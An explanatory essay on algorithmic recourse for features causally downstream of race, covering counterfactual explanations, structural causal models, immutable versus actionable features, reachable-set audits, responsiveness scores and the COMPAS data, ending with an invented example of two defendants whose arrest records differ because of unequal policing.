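# Algorithmic recourse when features are causally downstream of protected attributes

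## Recourse, protected attributes and causal models

Algorithmic recourse is a person's ability to obtain a favourable decision from a model by changing features within their control. A model here is a fitted formula that turns facts about someone into a score or a decision, and the features are the facts that go in, such as income, age and number of past loans. Lenders, employers and courts use such models. The textbook cases concern loans, where the advice is usually reasonable, such as closing two credit cards and paying off some debt before applying again.

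Recourse is harder in criminal courts. Suppose a defendant's risk score rates her as likely to reoffend, and her lawyer finds out that the score would have been lower with fewer prior arrests. She can try to avoid new arrests, but she can do very little about those already counted.

*Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019) contains a similar case. The researchers trained a small neural network on the records of Florida defendants. It predicted that one defendant, a Black woman over 45 with a felony charge and ten prior offences, would reoffend. Their software then found four altered versions of her that would have received the opposite prediction. One was white, one had nine prior offences and a misdemeanour charge, and the other two had no prior offences and a different sex or ethnicity. The researchers concede that she "cannot easily change"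 such features, but they defend the output as an accurate picture of the network and a possible sign of racial bias in it.

Each of those four altered versions is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of which feature values would have produced the favourable decision. All four are correct, but they give her almost nothing she can act on. Recourse, by contrast, is defined by Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, as the ability to change a model's decision by altering *actionable* inputs, which the person can change directly. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse*, express the difference as two questions from a rejected applicant: what profile would have got me the loan, and what actions would have led me to that profile?

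Race adds a further difficulty because it is a protected attribute, meaning that the law restricts unequal treatment based on it, and it can also be a cause of other features, such as arrest count. Explaining what this implies for recourse requires some formal concepts.

### The nearest counterfactual

The usual way to find a counterfactual explanation is to search for the smallest change that flips the decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, write the problem like this:

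$$x^{*} \in \arg\min_{x}\ \operatorname{dist}(x, x^{F}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x) \neq h(x^{F}),\quad x \in \mathcal{P}$$

Here $x^{F}$ is the person's actual list of feature values (F for "factual"), and $x$ is any candidate list. The model $h$ returns one of two decisions. The function $\operatorname{dist}$ measures how far apart two lists are, and whoever runs the search has to choose it. $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of plausible lists, which excludes people who could not exist. The notation $\arg\min$ means "the $x$ that makes the following quantity smallest". So the solution $x^{*}$ is the plausible list closest to $x^{F}$ for which the model returns the other decision.

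That formula allows a recommendation to become white. A common repair is to freeze the protected features. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) requires $x^{*}_{j} = x_{j}$ for the protected feature $j$, and says this ensures that recommendations alter only modifiable financial behaviour. That isn't true in general, because a search with race frozen could still recommend that the Florida defendant have no priors.

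Ustun and colleagues went further by searching over the set $A(x)$ of changes that are feasible for a particular person. They minimise the cost of an action $a$ from this set, subject to the model approving $x + a$. If the problem has no solution, no feasible action gets the person approved, and the decision is a fixed prediction.

All these versions assume that features are independently manipulable, meaning that the action in $x + a$ changes the features it targets and leaves every other feature as it was. This is usually false in a loan application, as an example from Karimi and colleagues shows. An applicant earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in savings. The lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000, and her total is $200,000. The nearest counterfactual has $5,000 more in savings, just enough for approval. But she could also seek a higher salary, and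 people who earn more tend to save more.

### Causal graphs, equations and interventions

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly causes. The direct causes of a variable are called its parents. Its descendants are the variables that can be reached from it by following one or more arrows forward, and they are said to be downstream of it. In the loan example, the only arrow between features goes from salary to savings, so savings are downstream of salary.

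A graph tells us which variables respond to which, without telling us by how much. A structural causal model adds an equation for every variable. In the notation of von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, each one has the form

$$V_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i)$$

where $\mathrm{PA}_i$ stands for the parents of variable $V_i$ and $U_i$ is an unobserved individual term. The individual term holds everything else about this person that bears on $V_i$, such as thrift, luck or a rich aunt. The sign $:=$ marks an assignment that runs one way only. Karimi and colleagues assume that loan applicants save 30 percent of salary, give or take, so that savings $:= 0.3 \times$ salary $+\ U$. A raise changes savings. A windfall in the bank does not change salary.

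An intervention is an action that sets or shifts a variable, which then affects the variables downstream. In the simplest kind, written $do(V_i := \theta)$, the modeller replaces the equation for $V_i$ with the constant $\theta$ and leaves the other equations unchanged. Karimi and colleagues also allow a softer kind that adds an amount to the equation's output. This suits someone who borrows $5,000 from family and keeps saving from each pay cheque, whereas fixing their savings at a constant would remove the effect of their pay.

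Given the equations, one can work out what would happen to a particular person after a particular action. The method comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and has three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. For a $10,000 raise, they go as follows.

1. **Infer the individual terms.** Thirty percent of $75,000 is $22,500, and the applicant has $25,000, so her savings term is $2,500. She saves a little more than the formula alone would predict.
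2. **Apply the action.** Strike out the equation for salary and write in $85,000.
3. **Recompute the rest.** Savings become $0.3 \times 85{,}000 + 2{,}500$, or $28,000.

| | Salary | Savings | Salary + 5 × savings | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 | refused |
| Nearest counterfactual | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 | approved |
| Raise, with savings wrongly held still | $85,000 | $25,000 | $210,000 | refused |
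| Raise, with savings recomputed | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 | approved |

The raise also increases savings by $3,000, and the two changes together are enough to reverse the decision. A search that ignores the effect of income on savings would have returned a $25,000 raise to achieve the same result.

Karimi and colleagues report that the $10,000 raise has about half the cost of the $5,000 in extra savings. Their cost measure divides each change by the range of that feature in the data and counts only the features the person acts on, so it excludes the $3,000 that the raise adds to savings. The reported ratio therefore implies that the range of salaries in their simulated population is about four times the range of savings. Whether a $10,000 raise is half as hard as saving $5,000 depends on the applicant. Karimi and colleagues do prove that, given the true causal model and a fixed cost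 measure, the lowest-cost intervention never has a higher cost than a feasible action derived from the nearest counterfactual.

The researchers also tested the method on a standard set of German credit records. One 32-year-old man had asked for a loan of 1,938 over 24 months and was classified as a bad risk. His nearest counterfactual was six years older. The causal method recommended that he wait one year and ask for 800 less, which would shorten the repayment period to 22 months without further action. Across 50 rejected applicants, the older approach recommended actions that took 39 percent more effort on average under one type of model and 65 percent more under another. These figures depend on equations that the researchers fitted by linear regression, and no applicant acted on the advice.

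Downstream effects can also make recourse harder. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine a lender who approves people whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1 unit. An applicant with income 1 and spending 0.5 would need only half a unit more income if her spending stayed the same. But her spending rises by $\alpha$ for each unit of extra income, so she needs a raise of $\frac{1}{2(1-\alpha)}$, which is a full unit if $\alpha$ is one half. If $\alpha$ is 1 or more, no raise is large enough.

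The same paper questions the first of Pearl's steps. Suppose a student fails an exam, goes to office hours as advised, and retakes the exam two weeks later. Her ability is probably the same, but her sleep and stress may have changed. The standard calculation keeps her individual term fixed, but in practice part of it is redrawn before the second decision. So a person who is told "do this and you will be approved" often has only some probability of approval.

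A bigger practical problem is that hardly anyone has the equations. The survey by Karimi and colleagues notes that observational data alone cannot identify either the equations or the graph, so part of the causal model has to be assumed. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) still assumes a known causal model and leaves uncertainty about the graph to future work. Researchers in the field mostly accept the need for such assumptions. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) calls causal relationships essential to actionable recourse and regards counterfactual explanations without them as useful mainly for auditing and debugging. That seems right, though a wrong graph also gives wrong advice.

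### What it means to be downstream of race

Von Kügelgen and colleagues include the protected attribute in the causal graph as a variable, with arrows running from it to other features. A feature is downstream of race if a path of arrows leads from race to it. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) gives ZIP codes as an example. Segregation and redlining (the refusal of lenders to serve Black neighbourhoods) linked race to address, though race doesn't determine anyone's address, so a model that uses ZIP codes partly reflects that history. An arrest count can also be downstream of race, for instance through where police patrol and whom they stop.

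An arrow from race to arrests stands for how institutions and other people treat those they take to be of a given race, not for an effect of skin or ancestry itself. In *COMPAS Analysis*, Plecko and Bareinboim draw an arrow from race to prior offence counts and explain that it can represent bias in policing or in the courts. They add that their analysis concerns the "signals" of race, or how others perceive it, because an analyst cannot manipulate race itself.

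*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) examined how race was recorded in the best-known dataset of Florida defendants, and found that a journalist who had helped compile it did not know how the county classified people by race. The paper cites the sociologist Pamela Oliver, who observed in Wisconsin that a person's recorded race can differ between records in a single jurisdiction. The race column holds somebody's judgement about the defendant's race, and a police officer acts on roughly the same kind of judgement.

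Researchers often apply the three steps to race. They keep the individual terms, set race to another value and recompute everything downstream. The result is the person's counterfactual twin, which is the causal model's prediction of what they would be like had their race been different. *Evidence Without Injustice* objects that in a racially stratified society one cannot change race and keep everything else fixed. Taken literally, the objection is mistaken about the calculation, which lets every descendant of race change. But it does have force against keeping the individual terms fixed, because it is not obvious which of a woman's unobserved traits would have stayed the same if she had lived as white from birth. The paper favors imagining the unjust processes removed over imagining the person's race changed.

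A feature can be causally downstream of race and still be changeable. Salary and savings, for example, are plausibly downstream of race, and people change both. Recourse depends on whether the feature also has a cause that the person can act on.

### COMPAS

Most research on these questions outside lending uses data from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool from Northpointe, now Equivant, that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. According to ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, the scores derive from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records, and the company keeps the exact calculation secret. Scores run from 1 to 10, and 5 or above counts as medium or high risk. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), reporters obtained the scores of 18,610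 people from Broward County, Florida, where officials used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters matched the pretrial scores to court and jail records to see who had a new arrest within two years. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk. The rating was about equally reliable for both groups, since 63 percent of the Black defendants and 59 percent of the white defendants rated medium or high risk did reoffend. In the reporters' regression, each additional prior raised the odds of such a rating by about 31 percent.

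The resulting file became the standard test case for fairness research, but it has known faults. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters applied their two-year cutoff to people who did not reoffend but forgot to apply it to those who did, which inflates the reoffending rate. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) relays advice to stop demonstrating new methods on the file, but researchers still do so, as in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025). Many studies also train their own model on the file, as the 2019 paper with the four altered defendants did, so their results describe that model and not COMPAS.

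Plecko and Bareinboim analysed the COMPAS ratings. The tool rated 52 percent of minority defendants as likely to reoffend and 35 percent of white defendants, a gap of 17 points. On their graph, about 7.5 of those points are an indirect effect of race through offence history and the current charge, 3 reflect differences in age and sex, and 5.5 are a direct effect of race. They take the direct effect as evidence that Northpointe discriminated purely on race. The data don't establish this, because the public file leaves out most of the 137 answers, and Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula includes education and whether the defendant has a job. Any effect of race through an omitted answer would appear as direct in their analysis.

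## Immutable, mutable and actionable features

To search for recourse, Ustun and colleagues list the changes open to a person, feature by feature. For each feature $j$, the set $A_j(x)$ contains the amounts by which a person with features $x$ could change it, including zero for leaving it alone. Together these sets form the action set $A(x)$. A feature is immutable if zero is the only entry for everyone, and conditionally immutable if zero is the only entry for some people. Having a PhD is conditionally immutable, because someone without a PhD can earn one but someone with a PhD cannot give it up. The researchers also exclude some changes that people do make, such as getting married, because they think a model should not count them as actionable.

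Whether an immutable feature prevents recourse also depends on how far the other features can change. A linear model adds up the weighted features and approves anyone whose total reaches a threshold. If one actionable feature has no limit, such a model gives everybody recourse. For example, enough extra income can offset any other feature. Real features have limits, so a single immutable feature can leave some people without recourse. Ustun and colleagues show that this can happen even with the most accurate model possible. Suppose an application has five yes-or-no features, and the chance of repayment exceeds one half only when all five are "yes". The most accurate model approves people with five yeses and refuses everyone else, so an applicant whose only "no" is on an immutable feature has no recourse.

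For features like income, the modeller has to choose a limit on how much the value can change. The researchers advise a loose limit, to avoid wrongly concluding that someone has no recourse. But some people's only recourse will then be unrealistic, such as a raise from $50,000 to $1 million.

### Three kinds of feature

These action sets are based on the assumption that a feature changes only when the person changes it. Karimi and colleagues point out that "immutable" and "not actionable" then mean the same thing, but that their meanings differ once features cause one another. For example, a person can't directly raise their credit score, but it may rise when their salary or savings do. Karimi and colleagues therefore divide features into three kinds. In their notation, $I$ is the set of features that the person acts on directly.

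| Kind | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable | race | neither the feature nor any of its ancestors is in $I$ |
| Mutable but not actionable | credit score | the feature is not in $I$, but its ancestors may be |
| Actionable | bank balance | the feature may be in $I$, subject to conditions |

The conditions on changing an actionable feature can involve its own value or the values of other features. For example, an applicant on a temporary visa may be unable to apply for credit, and a surgeon may refuse to operate until a patient's blood pressure is normal.

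If a feature is immutable, its causal ancestors must be treated as immutable too, because an intervention spreads to everything downstream. If a person could change a cause of race, the model's equations would then change race, contradicting the assumption that it is immutable. Karimi and colleagues give birthplace as an example of such a cause, so treating race as immutable means treating birthplace as immutable too. This does no harm, since nobody can change where they were born.

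The rule can do harm when the graph doesn't distinguish past from present values. For example, a feature that records whether someone has ever defaulted on a loan is immutable for a person who has defaulted. Low income is a plausible cause of default, so the rule would freeze income as well, and the search could no longer recommend a raise. But the default came from her income at the time, and she can still change her current income. Using separate variables for past and present income, and freezing only the past one, solves the problem.

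### What follows from being downstream of race

Under the closure rule, treating race as immutable also makes the causes of race immutable, but not its effects, such as income. Race may affect income through hiring and pay, but training, hours and choice of job also affect it, so a person can earn more by changing jobs while her race stays the same. Discrimination can still make each step raise her income less than it would someone else's, which makes recourse harder for her.

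A person cannot change a feature if she can neither set it directly nor act on any of its causes, and the causal graph is enough to show this.

If there is such a cause, the strength of its effect also matters. The applicant in the earlier example earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings. Suppose the lender now looks only at savings and requires $30,000, and she can raise her savings only by earning more. If she saves 30 percent of any extra pay, she needs a raise of about $16,700. If she saves 5 percent, she needs a raise of $100,000. The arrow from salary to savings is the same in both cases, but it is of little use to her in the second.

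### Age, postcode, late payments and education

Researchers disagree about how to classify some common features, such as age. Ustun and colleagues list age as immutable. Karimi and colleagues treat it as actionable but only allow it to increase, so their method could recommend that a 32-year-old wait a year. Age is better described as mutable but not actionable, because it changes with time and not by choice. It also increases during any other action that takes time. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) includes this effect in its constraints, so an applicant who adds two years of account history also becomes two years older. If a higher age lowers her score, the wait may cancel part of what she gained.

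A postcode is actionable in the sense that people can move house. Moving has downstream effects, since it changes a person's rent and resets her time at her current address, which some lenders also consider. It also requires a deposit and a willing landlord. Segregation is one reason postcodes are downstream of race, and it can also limit who can move. A modeller has to establish each of these facts separately.

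Whether a person can lower their number of late payments depends on how the lender counts them. A lifetime total can never fall, but a total for the past two years falls as old payments drop out, provided that the person pays on time from now on. In one experiment, Ustun and colleagues treated every feature as actionable except age and number of dependents. The resulting advice for a 28-year-old included reducing the number of payments 30 to 59 days late from one to zero and increasing the number 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. The first change requires waiting for the old payment to leave the record, and the second is absurd. Kothari and colleagues, using data from the same source, instead marked any history of late payment as unchangeable.

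Some lenders could make an immutable feature mutable by redefining it. Ustun and colleagues suggest replacing "has ever defaulted" with "has recently defaulted", which improves with time. The same distinction between lifetime and recent history applies to arrest counts.

A person's level of education can only rise, and it rises slowly. Ustun and colleagues allow it to increase, while *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* leaves it off the list of features that loan applicants can change. Either choice is defensible, depending on how long the applicant can wait for the money. A recommendation to get a degree doesn't help someone who needs a car loan this month.

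### When a feature is open to one person and closed to another

The labels so far are the same for everyone, but people's circumstances differ. One applicant can take on overtime, while another already works two jobs. The 2026 paper therefore narrows the action set for each person. Hard constraints rule out the features she cannot act on at all. Soft constraints are based on how difficult she finds the others, and the search penalizes changes to the difficult ones more heavily. The paper proposes asking applicants for both before generating any recommendation, for instance by having them cross out some features and rank the rest.

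The researchers tested the effect on simulated loan applicants modelled on the German credit records. Applicants could in principle change their income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. For each applicant, the researchers then ruled out changing some of these four features, chosen at random. Using full knowledge of the causal equations, they searched for a change that would win approval and leave the applicant with a plausible profile, meaning one at least as likely in the data as her current profile.

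| Features open to each applicant | Share for whom the search succeeded |
|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% |
| 3 | 79.6% |
| 2 | 53.9% |
| 1 | 22.0% |

Some of this decline comes from the plausibility requirement. Without it, the search succeeded more often, though the trend was similar. A faster method based on neural networks still found approved profiles for 83.6 percent of applicants when only one feature could change, but only 25.8 percent of those profiles were plausible. The average cost of successful recommendations hardly changed, but this offers limited reassurance because the average excludes people for whom the search found nothing.

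Soft constraints limited recourse much less. When applicants ranked the four features without excluding any, the full search succeeded as often as before. But even when it accounted for the rankings, it recommended acting on an applicant's least-preferred feature in 39 to 49 percent of cases, depending on how steeply the penalty rose with rank. If she cannot act on that feature, the advice is worthless, yet an audit would still count her as having recourse.

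These experiments involved no real applicants, and the researchers drew the constraints from distributions they chose. The results therefore show how quickly recourse can disappear as options close, but not how many options real applicants have. Closing features at random is also optimistic, because someone who can't raise her income probably can't add much to her savings either.

### Proving that a person has no recourse

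When software finds no permitted change that would lead to approval, there may be none, or the software may have missed one. Telling these cases apart requires a method that can prove that no such change exists.

For linear models, Ustun and colleagues provide one. Write $w_N$ and $w_A$ for the weights on the immutable and actionable features, $x_N$ and $x_A$ for their current values, and $w_0$ for the constant term. The person has a fixed prediction if

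$$w_0 + w_N^{\top} x_N + \max_{a \in A(x)} w_A^{\top}(x_A + a_A) < 0$$

Her total stays below the threshold of zero even when everything she can change takes its best permitted value. An integer-programming solver, a standard tool for optimisation over whole-number choices, returns either the easiest successful action or a proof that none exists. In the paper's tests, this took under a tenth of a second.

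Researchers audited recourse in models trained on the records of 30,000 credit card holders. The models differed in a penalty that pushes the training process to use fewer features. Everyone had recourse when the penalty was small, but as it grew, the models dropped actionable features and some people lost recourse. The error rate changed little, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to notice. Among people who still had recourse, the median cost rose from 0.20 to 0.39, which means that even the easiest successful action moves some feature by at least 39 percentiles of the population. By rerunning the audit with different action sets, the researchers traced the loss of recourse to the indicator for having ever defaulted.

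The proof doesn't carry over to models with complicated decision rules. Kothari and colleagues get round the problem by leaving the model out of the search. They first list every profile that the person could attain, which they call the reachable set:

$$R_A(x) = \{\,x + a \;:\; a \in A(x)\,\}$$

Then they run the model on each profile. The person has recourse if the model approves any of them; otherwise, her prediction is fixed. The list of profiles doesn't depend on the model, so an auditor can reuse it for any number of models.

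To build the list, the software finds the smallest permitted change, records the result, forbids that change and searches again until no permitted changes remain. The number of profiles grows exponentially with the number of features, so the software splits the features into groups that do not constrain one another and handles each group separately. If it stops early without finding an approved profile, it returns no verdict.

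An accurate model can produce fixed predictions. Kothari and colleagues give the example of a lender that knows only whether applicants have applied before and whether they are 60 or over. Among the 42 past applicants for whom both were true, 27 defaulted and 15 repaid. In every other group, most people repaid. The most accurate model therefore refuses the 42 and approves everyone else. Neither feature can change from "yes" to "no", so all 42 have fixed predictions, including the 15 who repaid.

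A model's error rate can be enough to prove that an applicant has recourse. Suppose that 20 percent of the people in a dataset who repaid have profiles that a given applicant could reach. If a model wrongly refuses fewer than 20 percent of the people who repaid, it must approve at least one of the profiles she could reach, so she has recourse under that model, whatever its internal form.

### How many loan applicants have fixed predictions

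Kothari and colleagues applied reachable sets to three public lending datasets. On each they trained a logistic regression (a linear model), a random forest (many decision trees whose votes are combined) and an XGBoost model (trees added one at a time to correct earlier errors). They converted continuous features such as income into bands because their method needs a finite list of profiles. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2024) later used the same datasets and types of model. Each percentage below is a share of the people the model refused.

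| Data | Records | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost, Kothari and colleagues | XGBoost, Cheon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity loans | 5,842 | 22.2% | 31.3% | 22.3% | 53.1% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 7.4% | 28.6% | 7.1% | 11.8% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 120,268 | 15.6% | 0.2% | 16.5% | 11.5% |

The two papers report identical figures for logistic regression and random forests, so they probably used the same data and constraints. The XGBoost figures are very different, most likely because the two teams trained different XGBoost models. In the earlier paper, the XGBoost results are close to those of the linear model on all three datasets, which suggests that those XGBoost models behaved almost linearly.

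Kothari and colleagues recommend choosing, among models of similar accuracy, the one with the fewest fixed predictions. On the FICO data they therefore prefer XGBoost to the random forest, but on the later figures XGBoost is the worst of the three. The advice is sound, though a developer has to audit the model she intends to use, since the type of model is a poor guide.

Ordinary recourse software also failed often in the experiments. DiCE, the program that produced the four altered versions of the Florida defendant, gave impossible advice to 42.1 percent of the people refused by XGBoost on the FICO data. For another 21.1 percent, it found no recourse although some existed. The linear method of Ustun and colleagues gave impossible advice to 41.1 percent of those refused by logistic regression. Both programs can enforce rules about single features, such as that a value can only increase, but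 they don't enforce rules that link features, such as that a person can't be single and married at once. When the linear method enforced only the simple rules, about 99 percent of the refused applicants appeared to have recourse, but only 77.8 percent did.

"True" here means true given the constraints. Kothari and colleagues say that they used only indisputable constraints, but some are open to dispute. On the German records they bar any change to the size of the loan, although an applicant can ask for less, and Karimi and colleagues recommended a smaller loan to a man in the same dataset. On the FICO data they hold an outside credit-risk score fixed and don't link it to anything the applicant does, although credit scores are the standard example of a feature that changes when its causes change. Both choices can only increase the number of fixed predictions.

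Leaving out personal limits, by contrast, can make the audit miss people who have no recourse. Kothari and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that an audit based on universal constraints can show that a model is harmful but not that it is safe. They suggest rerunning the audit with only the constraints that everyone accepts when people disagree about which features can change. That seems right, and it would probably shrink some of the percentages in the table.

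### Responsiveness scores

A person who does have recourse will want to know which feature to work on. Cheon and colleagues measure this with a responsiveness score, the share of permitted changes to one feature that lead to approval:

$$\mu_j(x) = \Pr\big(f(x + a) = \text{approve} \;\big|\; a \in A_j(x)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, and the set $A_j(x)$ now includes the downstream effects of changing feature $j$. In the paper's example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve her with two loans or none but refuse her with one, so the score for loans is two thirds. It would approve her with a guarantor, however many loans she has, so the score for a guarantor is 1. Her age cannot change, so its score is 0. If every feature has a score of 0 for a person, either the prediction is fixed or the person needs to change several features together.

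In the FICO data, a logistic regression model rejected 56.1 percent of applicants. Of these, 41.0 percent could have gained approval by changing one feature, and 36.8 percent would have needed to change two or more. The remaining 22.2 percent had fixed predictions, meaning that no change available to them would have led to approval.

Lenders often explain a refusal using SHAP or LIME, two methods that rank features by how much they contributed to a decision. On the same model, 77.3 percent of SHAP explanations and 92.7 percent of LIME explanations included no feature with a responsiveness score above zero. Removing immutable features from the ranking lowered the SHAP figure only to 70.3 percent. A feature can contribute heavily to a refusal even when changing it would not reverse the decision, for instance because the person cannot change it enough.

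Even a responsive feature can produce misleading advice. In a version of the Give Me Some Credit data with continuous features, one applicant was using 99 percent of her available credit. An XGBoost model would have approved her at 66 percent but not at 55 percent. For another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, the only change in income that would have led to approval was a drop of at least 581. Such advice accurately reflects the model, but no sensible lender would give it, which is a reason to fix the model.

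The score counts every permitted change equally, whether it is a small raise or an enormous one, and it depends on where the modeller sets the upper limit. Cheon and colleagues' own example also contradicts their claim that a score computed under universal constraints is an upper bound on the true one. If the 24-year-old can afford to pay off only one loan, the only change open to her leads to approval, and her score for loans rises from two thirds to 1. A score of zero, however, stays at zero when some changes are ruled out, which makes it the most trustworthy value.

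### What the causal model has to supply

In reachable sets, downstream effects are certain. For example, if account history grows by two years, so does age. Few downstream effects are this regular, and Kothari and colleagues leave probabilistic effects to future work. The omission matters most for features that are mutable but not actionable, because a person can change them only through their causes.

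The causal graph is enough to show that a person's actions cannot change a feature, but guaranteeing that an action will work usually requires the structural equations. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove that, in general, no amount or type of data can guarantee recourse without the true equations, unless the features the person acts on have no descendants.

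An abstract example from Plečko and colleagues, recast here as a course and a test with a pass mark of 1, shows why. Without the course, each person scores $U$, an individual term drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. In one causal model, people who take the course score $1 + U$. In the other, they score $1 - U$, so those who would have done well without the course do badly with it. Because the bell curve is symmetric, both models predict the same distribution of scores. But for someone who scored 0.5 without the course, the first model predicts 1.5 with it, a pass, and the second predicts 0.5, a fail. Even a randomised trial of the course could not distinguish the models, because each participant would take the test with the course or without it, but not both.

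The paper on imperfect knowledge offers two ways to proceed when only the graph is known. The first assumes that each individual term is added on at the end and follows a bell curve. It then averages over many possible equations that fit the data, which gives a range of outcomes for the applicant. Write $X_a$ for her uncertain features after action $a$, and let the model $h$ return a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 needed for approval. The method recommends the cheapest action for which

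$$\mathbb{E}[h(X_a)] \;\geq\; 0.5 + \gamma \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}[h(X_a)]}$$

The left side is the average result. The right side adds a safety margin that grows with the uncertainty, and a larger $\gamma$ makes the advice more cautious. The second method makes no assumption about the equations and estimates the average effect of the action on people similar to the applicant. It is safer when the first method's assumptions fail, but it ignores what is unusual about her. In the researchers' experiments, both gave more reliable advice than methods that commit to a single fitted equation, though both still need a correct graph.

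Plečko and colleagues instead use records of the same people before and after they act. Their exam example shows how much the outcome can change when part of a person's individual term is redrawn between decisions. Suppose the student scored 0, the pass mark is 1 and office hours add 1 point. If her individual term stayed the same, she would score exactly 1 and pass. If the part of it that reflects stress and sleep is redrawn, her chance of passing is one half.

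Ordinary data can support part of this calculation under a condition called post-recourse stability. The condition requires that the redrawn part comes from the same distribution as before, and that variables not downstream of the action stay the same. It fails if, say, people do better on a test simply because they have taken it before. When it holds, an analyst can use the scores of students who already attend office hours to estimate how scores would be spread if everyone attended. These data don't show whether a student who ranked low before would still rank low afterwards, so the analyst has to try a range of assumptions about this.

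With a fairly small number of before-and-after records, the analyst can estimate how closely a person's rank before the action predicts her rank after it, and test whether the assumed form of that relationship fits. If it doesn't fit, or if stability fails, the researchers offer another method that learns the effects directly from the paired records, but they prove guarantees for it only in the linear case.

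Such records are biased because people whom the model approved the first time have no reason to reapply. The methods account for this. They also account for some refused applicants not acting on the advice, as long as the decision to act depends only on features in the data. That is a strong assumption in lending, because the applicants who follow the advice are likely to be those with spare time, family help or money that the lender never recorded. Their results would make recourse look easier than it is for everyone else.

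## Why a person can rarely change an arrest record

Prior arrests are the standard example of a feature that race affects and that a defendant cannot change. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) write that the risk factors used in criminal justice may include features downstream of protected attributes, such as prior arrests, which racial profiling influences, and that such features are "therefore not genuinely actionable through individual behavior change".

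A person can rarely change an arrest record, but this doesn't follow from the record being causally downstream of race. Income is also downstream of race, and people can change it, so there must be another reason arrest records are so hard to change.

### Four obstacles

An arrest record concerns the past, so nothing a defendant does today can undo an arrest from 2019. A loan applicant cannot change last year's income either, but this obstacle is minor because next year's application will use a different year's income.

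A defendant also cannot lower her lifetime count of arrests, just as a borrower cannot lower a lifetime total of late payments. She can at best keep it from rising, though a court can sometimes clear her record. This limit comes from counting over a lifetime, not from race or policing.

An arrest record depends on police decisions as well as the person's own conduct. An officer has to be nearby, notice her and decide to arrest her, and officers sometimes arrest people who have done nothing wrong. So even her future arrests are only partly up to her, which makes the record mutable but not actionable.

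Finally, police decisions can vary with race, so two people who behave identically can end up with different records. This is the only one of the four obstacles that involves race.

Whether a defendant's arrest count can fall depends on how the score counts arrests, and race affects how hard it is to lower. A lifetime count can never fall, so a defendant with four priors would still have them even if the police had always treated everyone alike. If the score counts only recent arrests, old ones drop out and anyone's count can fall, but when the police are biased, this takes more effort for the people they arrest more readily.

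Read more charitably, Popoola and Sheppard may mean that a feature is "genuinely" actionable only if a person's own behaviour is enough to change it, which rules out an arrest record because an arrest also depends on the officer. But that standard excludes far too much, since a raise needs a willing employer and a guarantor has to agree to sign. It would also rule out the arrest record of a white defendant on a heavily patrolled street. The police do differ from employers in one important way, because a person turned down by one employer can apply to another but can't choose a more lenient police force without moving house.

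Popoola and Sheppard give criminal risk scores as the most serious failure of what they call actionability symmetry. This is the requirement that the average effort needed to get from a refusal to an approval should be about the same in every protected group. Nobody in any group can lower a lifetime count of arrests, so that alone doesn't violate the requirement. The inequality arises because groups differ in how many arrests their members already have, and so in how many members need some other way to lower their scores.

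### Two people with the same conduct

An invented example shows how these obstacles interact. Ruth and Dana have each committed one arrestable act a year for ten years. The chance of arrest for each act is 0.2 for Ruth and 0.4 for Dana, because officers watch Dana more closely. Ruth has 2 priors and Dana has 4, which are the expected numbers at those rates. A court scores defendants by their lifetime number of priors, minus 2 for anyone who finishes a treatment programme, and releases those who score 1 or less.

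| | Ruth | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Arrestable acts | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of arrest for each act | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Priors | 2 | 4 |
| Score now | 2, detained | 4, detained |
| Score after the programme | 0, released | 2, detained |

Neither woman can change her priors. Ruth still has recourse because the programme offsets hers, but Dana's prediction is fixed. If the police had treated Dana as they treated Ruth, she would have 2 priors and the programme would be enough to free her too. Officers' past decisions therefore determine whether the programme can help her now. Software that only lists the features a defendant can act on would give both women the same list, even though nothing on it would change Dana's prediction.

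Suppose instead that the court drops the programme and counts only arrests in the last five years. Someone who commits $m$ acts a year, each with arrest probability $p$, expects $5pm$ arrests in that window. To keep the expected score at 1 or below, she needs

$$m \leq \frac{1}{5p}$$

This allows Ruth one act a year and Dana one every two years. The window lets both of them change the feature, but Ruth can carry on as before while Dana has to halve her offending.

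The window also matters to people who stop offending entirely. If both women stop today, Ruth's expected count starts at 1 and Dana's at 2. Dana's falls by 0.4 for each year that drops out of the window, so she has to wait two and a half years for the score that Ruth has now. After five years, both counts are zero.

Each act Dana avoids lowers her expected count by 0.4, compared with 0.2 for Ruth, but this doesn't make up for Dana's higher starting count. Someone over the limit who commits $r$ acts a year has to cut back by $r - \frac{1}{5p}$, which increases with $p$. If both women committed two acts a year, Ruth would have to give up one a year and Dana one and a half.

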